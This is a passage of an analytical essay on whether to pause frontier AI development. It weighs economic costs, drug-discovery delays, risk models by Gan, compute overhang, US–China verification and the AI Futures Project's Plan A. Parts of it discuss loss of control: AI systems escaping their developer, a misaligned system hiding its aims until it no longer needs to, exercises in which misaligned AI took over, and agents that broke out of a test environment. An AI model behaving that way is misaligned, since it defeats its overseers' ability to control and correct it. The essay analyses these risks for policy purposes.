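A common reply to estimates like this is that a fall in share prices isn't a fall in production. Investors who take money out of AI put it into something else, and the electricity, engineers and construction crews that would have gone into new data centres can go into power grids, housing or ordinary factories. Companies outside AI recover in McCluskey's model, which fits this argument but isn't independent evidence for it, because he assumed that markets would overreact at first and then correct themselves.

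The argument that a pause would free resources for other uses is stronger over several years than over the first few months. Nobody can turn a half-built data centre into a hospital, and the company that borrowed to build the data centre still has to repay the loan. People whose savings have shrunk spend less, and banks that have lost money lend less. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the total value of Italy's stock market when the country blocked ChatGPT. But AI-related companies make up about half the value of the index in McCluskey's model, so a general pause could do far more damage.

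Governments could reduce the economic shock of a pause by announcing it in advance and setting clear conditions for ending it, because investors would then have less reason to fear it would become permanent.

### From discovery to the patient

A new drug has to go through discovery, clinical trials, approval and production before patients can benefit. A pause on frontier models would mostly affect discovery, so it would delay that benefit only where discovery is the bottleneck.

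Drug discovery means finding something in the body that a drug could act on, then a molecule that acts on it safely. Trials then test the drug in people, first mainly for safety and later for effectiveness, and commonly take six or seven years. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), aims to decide on most new drugs within 10 months of accepting an application, or six months for urgent ones. Finally, a company must make enough of the drug and get it to patients.

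Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic code. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. Nearly all of those 11 months went into testing and preparing for production, so a better AI model could have saved a few days at most.

Limited production can also delay medical benefits. The FDA approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but demand was so high that the drug was officially in short supply from 2022 until February 2025. A new discovery wouldn't have helped patients who went without the drug because there were too few factories to make it.

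A bottleneck can absorb a delay, as in this hypothetical example. Without a pause, researchers using AI would discover a drug in January 2028, and trials, approval and production would take another eight years. A pause would delay the discovery until January 2030.

- If doctors could have started trials immediately, patients get the drug in January 2038 instead of January 2036, so they wait the full two years longer.
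- If there would have been no money or staff for the trials until July 2029, patients would have had to wait until July 2037 anyway. The pause costs them six months.
- If the trials couldn't have started before January 2030, the pause costs patients nothing.

If a pause delays a drug's discovery by *p* years, and the drug would otherwise have waited *w* years for its trials to start, patients get it *p* − *w* years later, or on time if *w* is at least *p*. This formula leaves out any help that better AI might give with the trials.

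So far, there is more evidence that AI helps researchers find molecules than that it helps them find cures. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed the first phase of trials. Of these, 21 had succeeded, a much higher success rate than the industry average. In the second phase, researchers begin to test whether a drug works. Only four out of ten had succeeded there, which is about the usual rate. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI has made it easier to design a safe molecule without yet making it much easier to choose the right target.

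One of the most encouraging results is for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial is still needed to confirm the benefit.

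According to Insilico, finding the target and designing a candidate drug took about 18 months. By the time the results appeared, testing in people had taken more than three years and wasn't finished, so patients would still have been waiting even if AI had made discovery instant.

AI can sometimes help patients much faster by finding a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis medicine, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November. Doctors already knew a lot about its safety, and factories were already making it, so finding this use a year later could have delayed patients' access by nearly a year.

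Insilico and BenevolentAI used specialised systems, which a pause on frontier models might not restrict. Hospitals and drug companies could also use existing general models to read research, find suitable patients for trials and prepare applications to regulators.

Even where AI does part of a medical job well, it doesn't replace the rest. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Jones says this is because radiologists do much more than read scans.

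A pause would harm patients most if a stronger model could do something that today's models can't. About nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If a future model could reliably predict which ones would fail, companies could use their trial places and money for better candidates. This would help even where trials limit the pace of drug development, and a pause would delay the entire benefit. Nobody has yet shown that a model can make such predictions, and doing so may require more data about human biology as well as better AI.

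Discovery is also the bottleneck for diseases that nobody understands well enough to treat, including several forms of dementia. People with these diseases have the most to lose from a long pause, because there is no backlog of promising drugs to test in the meantime. Where good candidate drugs already exist, a government could help patients more by paying for extra trials, or by building factories before the results are in, as the United States did with Covid vaccines.

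## How a pause changes the risk of catastrophe

A pause could be worth the lost growth and delayed cures if it made a disaster much less likely. But stopping work for a year doesn't make AI safer unless people use the time to learn how to control stronger models. Otherwise, developers face the same dangers when they resume. Existing models can also still do harm during the pause.

Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The risk has two sources, state hazard and step hazard. State hazard grows with each month that a model of a given capability is in use. If an AI system has a small chance each month of escaping its developer's control, it has roughly twice that chance over two months. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, because nobody yet knows how that model will behave. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

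A pause stops step hazard, the risk that comes with each new advance, but state hazard, the risk that builds up with time spent at the current level, continues. July's attack on Hugging Face looks like a case of state hazard. OpenAI was testing models it already had, so a ban on training the next one wouldn't have prevented the attack. In a slowdown, developers take all the same steps over more months, so the total danger rises unless they learn something useful in the extra time.

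### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It covers the "takeoff", the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed.

At full speed, a frontier lab in the model uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. Stronger AI systems also speed up the research that produces their successors, so the second half of the rise in capability takes only about three months. Three-quarters of the danger falls in those months.

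Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects people against every later model. The hazard in a given month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *v* the speed at which capability is rising. During a pause *v* is zero, so only *h* remains, and it shrinks as *S* grows. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of it leaves about 36%.

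Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of a catastrophe is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The probability is slightly lower than the sum because a catastrophe can happen only once. At full speed, *H* is 1.386 over the whole takeoff. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−1.386), or 25%, so the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

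The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The group also guessed that strict, independently assessed limits on risk could reduce the 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would result in that 40%, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. At that productivity, a year of research reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the state hazard of waiting adds 0.018. The total, 0.511, corresponds to a probability of 40%. The model can't show that a year's pause would work, because Gan assumed that it would. It is more useful for showing how the result changes with the timing of a pause, the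 use of the compute and the productivity of the research.

The study is also a working paper by a single author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of it.

### Where the freed compute goes

Gan compared two 12-month pauses on capability research. Moving the freed compute to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 54.8 percentage points, from 75% to about 20%. An all-inference pause, which gives customers all the compute, lowers it by only 12.3 points, to about 63%.

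Moving the freed compute to safety research raises its share elevenfold, from 5% to 55%, but Gan assumes that researchers learn only 2.16 times as fast. Half of what they normally learn comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying the models people already use, so the lab still learns at half its usual rate when customers get all the compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share.

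The table shows how the results change if safety research works better or worse than in the main scenario. In every row the risk at full speed is 75%, and each pause starts on the date that reduces risk the most.

| Productivity of safety research | Fall in risk if freed compute goes to safety | Fall in risk if all compute goes to customers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the main scenario | 20.8 points | 6.4 points |
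| Half | 35.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Main scenario | 54.8 points | 12.3 points |
| One and a half times | 65.5 points | 16.7 points |

The all-inference pause is easier to verify, but in the main scenario it removes less than a quarter as much risk.

Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results of everything they run on their safety compute, along with nearly all the code. A company that secretly used this compute to build better models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. A pause would still reduce risk if some safety compute also advanced capability. When Gan assumed that a fifth of it did, the reduction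 in risk fell from 54.8 points to 48.7.

A lower starting risk makes the gain much smaller. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though not for exactly the same event. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same proportional cut in hazard would reduce it to about 1.7%, a gain of about 8 percentage points for the same year of lost progress.

Some of the reduction in risk doesn't require a pause. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed lowers the risk by 29.1 points. This fits Winter and Bullock's argument in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, although Gan's version would leave customers with less compute.

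### Learn-then-replay

The policy that does best in Gan's model, "learn-then-replay", relies on the growth of compute. A lab first puts all its compute into safety research for a year, during which its models get no stronger. It then develops them along the path it would have followed at full speed, reaching each stage exactly one year late.

By the time the lab resumes development, its total compute has quadrupled. Work that would have taken 50% of its compute now takes 12.5%, and the lab can keep using the other 87.5% to produce safety knowledge, so it learns almost as fast during development as it did during the pause.

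In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Both figures assume that safety research is as productive as in the paper's main scenario. The risk under learn-then-replay rises to 8% if productivity is 69% of that level, which Gan calls the productivity bound. This is the lowest productivity at which the policy still keeps each month's hazard below a set ceiling.

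Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is this small because compute keeps growing and services improve, so most of the value comes near the end of the five years. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, the loss would be 43%. A company could hardly survive that long without customers, so a government would probably have to pay its bills.

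Gan also calculated a version with smaller losses for customers, for a regulator who is confident that safety research is at least as productive as in the main scenario. The lab learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but they still lose about half of the value in the first two years. The risk is again 8%.

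If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could bring the final model's state hazard down to Gan's monthly ceiling in time. Without any safety knowledge, that hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes nearly three months even with all compute devoted to safety, for a total of at least 17.2 months. That is 57% of the 30 months available at most, which consist of the 18-month takeoff and a delay of up to 12 months before a foreign rival catches up.

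### Does safety research need stronger models?

People who support a pause can disagree about when it should start. An early pause is less risky while it lasts because the models in use are weaker, but a later one gives researchers stronger models to study and to use in their research.

Gan values a month's pause at

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* the hazard still to come, and *w* the hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start of the takeoff, with the usual share of compute going to safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as the takeoff continues, and after month 15.9 it is negative. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little of the danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

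The AI Futures Project puts more weight on time gained later, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, said he thinks even a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. But he thinks a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might plausibly solve it in a few years.

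That plan works only if the AI systems doing the research are already aligned. Kokotajlo himself warns that a misaligned system might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. People would then be relying on that system's own research to judge whether it was trustworthy.

No direct measurement seems able to settle the matter. Amodei has argued that researchers get much more safety work done with current models than they could a few years ago. But as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much any amount of safety research reduces the risk. Researchers could give similar teams the same alignment problem and models of different generations, then compare their progress, but this would measure progress on the problem rather than the reduction in risk.

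Gan tested how much the answer matters. When safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff, an immediate pause was still best. When instead half of what researchers learned from early models no longer applied to the final ones, the best date for the pause moved to month 2.1, but waiting until then brought almost no gain. A long wait helped only when both changes were combined. The best date was then month 9.2, and the pause reduced risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

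On these figures, pausing a little too early is less harmful than pausing too late. But a threefold improvement is tiny compared with what Kokotajlo's billion fast researchers might achieve, so the test doesn't refute his view. It suggests only that stronger models would have to help enormously before waiting for them became clearly worthwhile.

A pause starting now is even harder to assess, because the takeoff in Gan's model hasn't begun. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for the first AI that fully automates software engineering. All of them want aggressive limits by then. Some think starting today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

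### Compute overhang

When a pause on training ends, developers may have far more compute than when it began, which is known as a compute overhang. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo warned that if an agreement to hold back recursive self-improvement broke down, developers would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have used.

If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in about 40. In Gan's model, research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute makes research with a given AI model ten times as fast. By the same equations, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would take about 8 months with ten times the compute and about 3 months with a hundred times.

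In Gan's model, the overhang makes people slightly safer because developers pass through the most dangerous levels of capability more quickly. Less state hazard builds up as a result, and step hazard doesn't depend on speed. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, because the AI model that stays in use during the pause is already too dangerous.

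This result is hard to believe outside the model. More chips don't make people any faster at inspecting an AI system, noticing an attack or passing a law. If people need several weeks to find out what is wrong with each new system, a 3-month takeoff is much more dangerous than an 18-month one. Gan accepts that the result could reverse if danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

Kokotajlo's remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that everyone returns roughly to where they started. His group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It could also discourage countries from leaving, since they would lose much of what they had built. But those data centres would be running services people depended on, and each government would have to trust the other side to destroy its own just when trust had failed. Destroying chips also wouldn't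 undo any improvement in algorithms.

Ending the production of chips that can train frontier models would prevent much of the compute overhang from building up. Another approach is to control how developers use the surplus. Learn-then-replay, for example, depends on a large surplus but limits capability research to 12.5% of total compute and leaves the rest for safety. The surplus could protect people if the pause ends under that rule, but endanger them if it ends in a race.

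### Rivals who keep going

A country can pause alone only until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and American companies would produce nothing new to copy during a pause.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan expresses this with a simple formula for the catch-up time in months:

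*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and *u* is the ratio of its progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. As the gap closes, there is less to copy, so closing the last part depends on the follower's own research. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9, so copying provides roughly four-fifths of the follower's progress at that point. Gan derived this share from the 12-month estimate, so it is only as reliable as that estimate.

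Gan then simulated the takeoff with two countries. The results depend heavily on whether the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes the takeoff. It might stop being dangerous at that point, for example because the leader uses its own AI to defend everyone, or it might remain dangerous until the follower finishes too.

| What the countries do | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
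|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Even under the more favourable assumption, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake, but both countries could pause for 36 months, which would leave a risk of 2.3%.

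Under the less favourable assumption, a leader that pauses alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the follower's AI remains nearly as dangerous as before. Sharing safety research then reduces the risk more than extending the pause does. If the follower adopts half of what the leader learns, the risk after a unilateral pause is 47% instead of 94%.

Other ways of slowing down can be worse than racing. Two examples are a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. Counting only the leader's AI, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule lowers it to 68%. But when Gan included a rival that kept racing and made the favourable assumption about the finish, the risk for the world rose from 80% to 97% with the ceiling and 87% with the older-models rule. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, so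 the rival closes in when it and the leader have extremely capable models, and the world faces two sources of danger for longer.

### How long an agreement can last

Two countries that agree to pause have to catch cheating early enough to respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this as a game in which each country can keep the agreement or secretly continue development. In the paper's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 units to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both return to the open race.

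Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which is true when *p* is at least about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation. But if a country cheats anyway, it still has a 68% chance of success, which may be far too high for a government that fears catastrophe.

Inspectors also have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, because growing compute would let the follower catch up sooner if it cheated. It would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. To keep the same 32% chance of detecting the cheating, the countries need about twice as much monitoring after two years as at the beginning. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to maintain that chance costs more than the countries gain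 from the agreement once the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, cooperation would be worth more to them and the agreement could last until month 25.5. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

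Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so these dates aren't forecasts. When Gan replaced the game's mild risks with those of the 75% scenario, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable.

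In the game, cheating also counts as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the same simulation, the leader still finishes the takeoff first after the pause ends, even if the follower cheats from the start. Cheating for a temporary lead is worthwhile only if a country can use the lead decisively, such as by disabling its rival's data centres.

The more dependable conclusion is that an inspection system fast enough at the start may be too slow two years later. The countries would have to improve it steadily or limit the growth of compute. Rivals of similar strength would have less time from the beginning. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between the two couldn't start at Gan's standard monitoring cost.

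### The case that a pause backfires

Suppose the United States and China stop frontier training for three years. Safety researchers make little progress because today's models are too weak to help and too different from their successors for researchers to learn much from them. Factories keep making chips, and compute grows 64-fold. Then one government finds, or merely suspects, that the other has been cheating, and both start racing again. Takeoff now takes less than four months, and the less careful country may be ahead because of its secret programme. People would have given up three years of new medicines and growth, and the race would be more dangerous than it would have been without the pause.

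Each part of this story is plausible, and several would do more harm together. A fast restart is less dangerous if researchers have learned how to control the models, as is a failure to learn if the agreement holds. The argument is strongest against a long pause that lets compute grow without any plan for how to resume. It is much weaker against a short pause early in the takeoff that devotes the freed compute to safety. In Gan's single-country model, that kind of pause lowers risk by about 21 points even when safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario.

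Developing AI at full speed is also more dangerous if safety research is less productive. When Gan halves the productivity of safety research but keeps the underlying dangers the same, the risk without a pause rises from 75% to 93.5%. Some safety measures take time, and Kokotajlo doubts that anyone could build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. He compares it to building a safe car without paying for seat belts or airbags.

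In response to the fear that China would win the AI race, the AI Futures Project argues that American restraint would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American work, and that China might choose to slow down as well. If China didn't, and was about to take the lead, the project says the United States could speed up again. Speeding up would protect the American lead but not the safety gains, since the race would resume under greater pressure.

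Its better answer is that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined foreign government, so racing ahead may just give China the same abilities a little later. If companies used a pause to improve security, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the level of capability where a lead matters most. Gan's figures support this. When the follower could copy only half as fast, it needed 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. With the leader pausing for as long as it safely could, the risk of catastrophe fell from 29% to 18%, under the favourable assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

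Winter and Bullock would hold off on heavy regulation for now and build governments' ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This would avoid wasting a pause on weak models. But the AI Futures Project warns that if governments wait, they may change their minds, or agree that AI has reached the critical level only after it has passed that level. The group therefore wants to test milder limits now, so that officials and companies know how to impose stricter ones quickly.

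Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, his group's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

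## Whether a pause makes prosperity before superintelligence more likely

A pause could also change the order in which prosperity and superintelligence arrive. It makes prosperity more likely to come first only if it delays superintelligence more than it delays prosperity.

### A race between two dates

Let *W* be the year in which most people would become much richer at full speed, and *D* the year in which superintelligence would arrive. A pause of *L* years moves *D* back by *L* years, minus the time *r* that developers regain afterwards through compute overhang. It moves *W* back by *k* × *L*, where *k* is the share of progress towards prosperity that depends on better models. If existing models were enough to make people rich, *k* would be 0. If every gain needed a new model, *k* would be 1. Prosperity comes first if

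*W* + *k* × *L* < *D* + *L* − *r*

Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and prosperity in 2034, and the pause lasts six years. These numbers and the values of *k* and *r* in the table are invented.

| *k* | Years regained (*r*) | Prosperity | Superintelligence | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2035.5 | 2036 | Prosperity |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2037 | 2036 | Superintelligence |
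| 0.25 | 1 | 2035.5 | 2035 | Superintelligence |

Rearranging the formula gives the shortest pause that would put prosperity first:

*L* > (*W* − *D* + *r*) / (1 − *k*)

With the same dates and no overhang, the pause must last more than 5.3 years if *k* is 0.25, 8 years if it is 0.5 and 16 years if it is 0.75. If *k* is 1, no pause is long enough, because each extra year of pause delays both dates by a year.

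*k* would probably rise during a pause, as people ran out of new uses for existing models. If it is 0.25 for the first four years and 0.75 after that, a six-year pause delays prosperity until 2036.5, half a year after superintelligence. The pause would have to last more than eight years for prosperity to come first.

Nobody has measured *k*, and its value depends on how much richer people are supposed to become. Based on Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, existing models could provide most of AI's productivity gain by 2030 if AI changes the economy modestly, but little of it if AI changes the economy drastically.

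If prosperity would come before superintelligence even without a pause, a pause is not needed to achieve that order. This could happen if superintelligence is still decades away.

### What counts as being much richer

GDP is an unreliable way to date *W*. The economist Philip Trammell explains that statisticians measure growth in real consumption by taking the growth in the quantity of each good and weighting it by the good's share of spending:

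*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ

If a household spends 1% of its budget on medicine and AI doubles the amount of medicine it gets, its measured consumption rises by only 1%, even if the medicine saves someone's life. Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can build more of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other doing so.

Average income can also be a misleading measure of prosperity. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy booms but workers as a group gain almost nothing, because their share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI and found that when AI lets capital replicate itself, growth typically speeds up and labour's share of income falls. An economy could therefore grow very fast for years before most people became much richer, unless its government shared out the gains.

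### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed wealth-first scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Daniel Kokotajlo describes the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries make their deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections. Companies then continue at a cautious pace until the mid-2030s, when AI is as good as a top human expert in basically every profession. The countries then halt capability progress again, but companies can keep copying the AI and building robots. This halt lasts until researchers have solved alignment, around 2040 in the scenario.

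People become rich well before then. In the AI Futures Project's own economic model, the American economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year.

The growth comes from adding workers. An AI that can do everything a human expert can do is, for economic purposes, another worker, and factories can make chips and robots much faster than people can raise children. Kokotajlo expects this artificial workforce to double once or twice a year. If it started at 1% of the human workforce and doubled twice a year, it would match the human workforce after a little more than three years. From then on, the whole economy would grow almost as fast as the artificial workforce.

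In the scenario, governments find this growth too destabilising and limit it to about one doubling a year. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, they let chip and robot production grow no more than fourfold a year and require companies to buy permits. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and a permit costs around $200,000 per robot.

Governments use the money from permits to pay a citizens' dividend. If the American government sold all 80 million robot permits in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. That is close to the $45,000 dividend the review gives for 2032. People need this income because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

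Other accounts of the dividend give very different amounts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* describes a payment of $1 million a year that reaches $10 million by 2040.

Alexander's figures imply a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy growing by 85% a year would become only 3.4 times as large. Much of the difference may come from his measure of the dividend, which follows compute production and is adjusted for steeply falling prices. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to how well people would live. Kokotajlo describes the change more concretely, with robots building new apartments for anyone who wants one and most goods becoming very cheap. He also expects the period to be "bewildering and scary".

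### How likely is Plan A?

The scenario gives a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe even under the plan. If both estimates are right, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. Both estimates are judgements by people who support the plan.

Even if the two countries make the deal, it may not last until 2040. In the comments under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reply based on the project's modelling gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before then, and about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches top-expert AI undetected by 2040.

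A deal that fails late might still let prosperity arrive before superintelligence. If the chance of failure were the same every year from 2030 to 2040 and added up to 50% over the decade, the deal would have a 76% chance of lasting until 2034. By then the economy would have been growing by around 85% a year for a year or two.

But that prosperity might not survive the end of the deal, when governments are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began. By the mid-2030s those data centres would be doing much of the work, and the dividend would depend on them. People who had given up their jobs could lose most of their income just as the race to superintelligence resumed.

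Kokotajlo thinks the plan is more likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI system, probably early on, when they have little experience.

The group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises on the future of AI. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But in roughly two of those ten, the countries restricted compute tightly without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so after several years researchers had made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The players' choices are weak evidence about what governments would do, but these exercises illustrate how a long pause could achieve very little.

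### Why the level matters more than the length

The group's main alternative, Plan S, would stop developers from creating new AI models but let people keep using existing ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo guesses that even if progress stopped at today's level, AI would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. That would be a large change, but far smaller than the change from an economy almost doubling every year.

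To see how much the level matters, suppose "much richer" means an average income five times as high as when the pause starts. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Level of AI during the pause | Growth per year | Years until income is five times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models, using Anthropic's uncorrected estimate | 3.6% | 45 |
| Top-expert AI, low guess in *Plan A by AI 2040* | 30% | 6.1 |
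| Top-expert AI, high guess in *Plan A by AI 2040* | 60% | 3.4 |
| Top-expert AI, Plan A's own figure | 85% | 2.6 |

The first row is generous because it treats output per hour as income and assumes that existing models could keep raising growth for 45 years, while Anthropic's estimate covers only ten. Even so, a ten-year pause at today's level would make people only about 42% richer. A pause of three to six years at the top-expert level could make them five times as rich, if the forecasts in the other rows are even roughly right.

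In the two-date model, *k* depends on how capable AI is when the pause starts. If AI still can't do most jobs, most of the expected wealth depends on better models, so *k* is high and a longer pause delays both prosperity and superintelligence. Once AI can do most jobs, people mainly need more copies of it, so *k* is close to 0 and nearly all of the pause helps prosperity come first.

A long pause at a low level also has more time to break down. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because treaties don't last. By that reasoning, a 45-year pause would be unreliable. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could also make progress using hidden chips, and training a dangerous model will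 get cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander adds that people might need advanced AI for protection from other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

Pausing at a higher level of capability is more dangerous, though. AI that matches top experts at everything also matches top AI researchers, so superintelligence could be only months away if the pause fails. Kokotajlo believes there is a "sweet spot" at which AI is weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary methods but strong enough to transform the economy.

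Nobody knows whether that sweet spot exists. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post argues that people would lose control of millions of highly intelligent agents however closely governments watched them. The project's side replies that those agents would run on monitored chips, and that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. This addresses the worry about a hidden laboratory better than the worry about losing control of the legal agents. In July, OpenAI agents that were less capable than top experts broke out of a test environment.

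Building up chips during a pause would make people rich, but it would also speed up a race if the deal broke down. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, calls this build-up "dry tinder". He would rather limit new data centres and let software improve. That would reduce *r*, the time developers regain, but also slow the growth of the artificial workforce. Kokotajlo finds the proposal reasonable but points out that governments can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. He also thinks new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of a familiar one.

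### Objections to Plan A

Plan A's growth forecast matters most for the wealth-first scenario, and critics have attacked it heavily. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely supports the plan but forecasts growth of only 30% to 60% a year, partly because limits on robots would hold the economy back. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique early drafts, also doubts that AI would spread through the economy so quickly.

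The journalist Shakeel Hashim replies that slower growth would hardly change the plan's recommendations. This is a fair defence of the safety measures, but slower growth matters for whether prosperity comes before superintelligence. If the weak links that Charles Jones describes held growth to 5% a year even with top-expert AI, income would take 33 years to rise fivefold, far longer than the pause in Plan A.

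Other critics don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, thinks these critics should say so plainly and oppose any plan like it. Alexander agrees that the argument for the plan fails if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

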